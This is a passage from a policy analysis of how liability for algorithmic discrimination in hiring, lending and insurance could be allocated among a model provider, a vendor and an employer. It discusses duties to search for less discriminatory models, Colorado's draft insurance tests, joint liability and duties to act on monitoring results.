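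Colorado repealed the duty of care before it took effect, so no court decided how much evidence would rebut the presumption. V's incentive to take the extra step now comes mainly from the share of damages it expects to pay under the relative-fault rule.

### A duty to look for a less discriminatory model

Another approach is for the law to explicitly require the missing step, a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before a firm deploys one. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) propose this in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Two models can each be right about 80 people in 100 but wrong about different people, so one may reject far more women than the other. Computer scientists call this *model multiplicity*. Black and colleagues infer from it that a developer can almost always find a model that is as accurate as its first one and has a smaller gap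 between groups. They also think audits and impact assessments would have a clearer purpose if a bad finding triggered such a search.

In a disparate impact case, the applicant must usually identify a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues would first require the defendant to show that it had looked for one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) supplies a strong practical argument for this requirement. The straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data, and a rejected applicant has neither. Under the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, employers are already supposed to look for alternatives when they validate a test, but the EEOC intends to withdraw the guidelines.

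The best-known search involved Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loan applications. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its training settings. Black and colleagues report that this produced models with smaller gaps and comparable performance, although the monitor explored only part of the development process.

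Sceptics ask when a firm may stop looking for a less discriminatory model, since the next one might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for deciding. The firm retrains its model repeatedly with random variations, and a statistical procedure puts an upper limit on how much one more attempt is likely to reduce the gap. The firm stops when that limit falls below the cost of an attempt divided by the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point. If another model costs $500 to train and each point is worth $10,000, the firm stops when the limit is below 0.05 points.

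On public credit and housing data, training more models brought only tiny gains after about 60, and in several cases after fewer than ten. At least for small models, this largely answers the claim that a search has no end. But the firm chooses how much it values fairness, and at $1,000 a point it could stop as soon as the expected improvement fell below half a point. The result also covers only retraining, and a much better model might need different data. M could hardly retrain a large language model 60 times, though V could cheaply compare 60 sets of instructions or several providers' models.

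*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that past data alone is not enough to judge a proposed alternative to V's model. Given enough freedom, an applicant's expert can nearly always build a model that beats V's on the records before the court, for instance by memorising them, but performs badly on new applicants. Developers guard against this by testing on data they set aside, but by the time of a trial both sides have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work better in future, and must be more suspicious of a complicated one.

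Some outcomes are also missing. A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and E never learns how well its rejected applicants would have worked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test that uses limited data to assess whether a better alternative exists. The test could help a regulator, but it would not show which model to use instead.

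Firms may also argue that narrowing the gap necessarily reduces accuracy, but Laufer and colleagues find that this is true only above a certain level of accuracy. They measure a tool's usefulness as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, weighting the false positive rate by how serious mistakes are. With a weight of one, the tool in the earlier example, which passed 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, scores 560/700 − 140/1,300, or 0.69. A tool that passed all 700 capable applicants and 300 incapable ones from group B would pass 500 from each group and score 0.77.

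That tool would have to identify capable people without error, so the calculation shows only that equal selection rates are mathematically possible without a loss on this measure. The tool would also give E 1,000 people to interview instead of 700. But even with 700 interviews split equally, a perfect tool could find 550 capable people, only ten fewer than the original tool found. V would therefore need better evidence than a general claim that there is a trade-off.

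Finding the best alternative can be computationally intractable, but Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get close to it. They also retrained a standard model up to 100 times on census data and kept the version with the smallest gap. The gap usually shrank on new data too, with no loss of usefulness.

Under this duty, V would pay for harm that a reasonable search would have prevented, and applicants would bear the rest. The main objection is that "reasonable" and "equally effective" are vague. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model's performance, while others accept one that is less accurate than the current model but better than an earlier version. A firm that tolerates no loss of performance will find fewer alternatives. Opponents of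 disparate impact would add that choosing a model based on its results by race is itself discriminatory, although V would apply the chosen model to everyone in the same way.

### Thresholds for one industry

A regulator that knows an industry well can decide how large a gap in outcomes between groups requires action. Colorado has tried this with insurance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers that use outside data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, to have a system for finding out whether using that data leads to unfair racial discrimination. Insurers must also remedy any discrimination that the Division's tests detect.

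The Division drafted tests for life insurers in 2023. Its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have worked in stages:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race from their name and address.
2. It compares approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with the rate for white applicants, and may allow for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of policy.
3. If a difference is statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer investigates which data caused it. Premiums have a similar test, with a 5% trigger.
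4. It models its decisions twice, with and without estimated race. If the weight on a piece of outside data changes, the rule treats that data as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to fix the problem.

The five-point figure triggers an investigation rather than setting a legal maximum, so the draft falls between an audit and an outcome standard. Its early and last stages both have flaws. An insurer that approves 90% of 1,000 white applicants and 84% of 100 Black applicants has a six-point gap, but the sample is too small for the gap to be statistically significant, so the insurer can stop there. In the last stage, the draft does not specify how much a weight has to change. Almost any data correlated with race will show some change, so an insurer that reaches this stage would be very unlikely to pass.

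Colorado has still not adopted the tests. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Division excused life insurers from reporting test results for two years and said it expected them in later reports. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a version reissued in June 2026 extends the waiver until the Division adopts testing rules, and also covers car and health insurers. The duty to remedy what the tests detect therefore has little to apply to. Yet, as Bowen notes, the 2026 AI act deems insurers subject to this regulation compliant with the act's requirements in the practice of insurance.

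If the draft became law, the insurer would have to pay to fix any gap that failed the tests, even when a vendor had supplied the score. Applicants would still be subject to smaller gaps. A fixed trigger also gives firms a reason to aim just below it, and a five-point gap means something very different when 95% of applicants succeed than when 10% do. Regulators could set separate triggers for hiring, lending and insurance, but each would need data that many employers do not collect.

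### Liability for the whole loss

If V and E were jointly and severally liable and one of them could not pay, the other would bear the loss instead of the applicant.

Joint liability can also change what firms do. In the model, V does nothing if its share is 30%. Suppose V is jointly liable and there is a 20% chance that E cannot pay its 70%. V's expected share is then 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 44%, which is above the 37.5% threshold, so V takes the step. E would also have a reason to avoid vendors that are uninsured or close to bankruptcy.

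Under joint liability, the residual harm would fall on whichever liable firm had the most money. That firm might be only slightly at fault, and M, the richest of the three, might respond by refusing to supply small vendors or by charging them more. Joint liability would also do nothing for an applicant if following the process were a full defence, because no firm would be liable. Joint liability works best when the firm that pays has a right to recover the others' shares, but the Supreme Court has refused to create that right under Title VII.

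### Acting on what monitoring finds

Some unfairness only becomes visible after deployment. Laufer and colleagues imagine a firm choosing between two models that look identical in testing. It picks one at random, and data from real applicants later show that the other has a smaller gap between groups. Penalising the firm for its original choice seems unfair because it couldn't have known about the difference, but letting it keep using the worse model after the data come in is much harder to defend.

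A duty to act on monitoring would make the firm responsible once it learns of the problem. Colorado's 2024 act included part of this duty. If V's own tests or a credible report from E showed that the tool had caused discrimination, V had to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of within 90 days. The act did not specify a repair, but a vendor that kept selling the tool unchanged would have struggled to show reasonable care. Insurance regulators are still pursuing the idea. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) reports a proposal that would require insurers to test their AI on an ongoing basis and have ways of halting its unauthorised actions.

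Applicants would bear the harm that occurs before anyone notices. If the 40 of avoidable harm in the model builds up evenly over a year, E notices after three months, and V takes the full 90 days to respond, about half of it will have occurred by then. After that, whichever firm can fix the problem but has not done so should be responsible for the harm. E could stop using the tool at once, but only V could replace the criterion.

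As with Colorado's duty to disclose known limitations, a firm may prefer not to look. The duty therefore has to require the firm to monitor at a set frequency and compare groups. It also needs a standard, set by someone other than the firm, for when a gap is large enough to require action. The duty suits M because it does not require foresight. M may be unable to predict that V will build a hiring tool, but it can investigate when V reports that the model gives lower scores to women with career breaks, and warn other customers who use the model for the same purpose.
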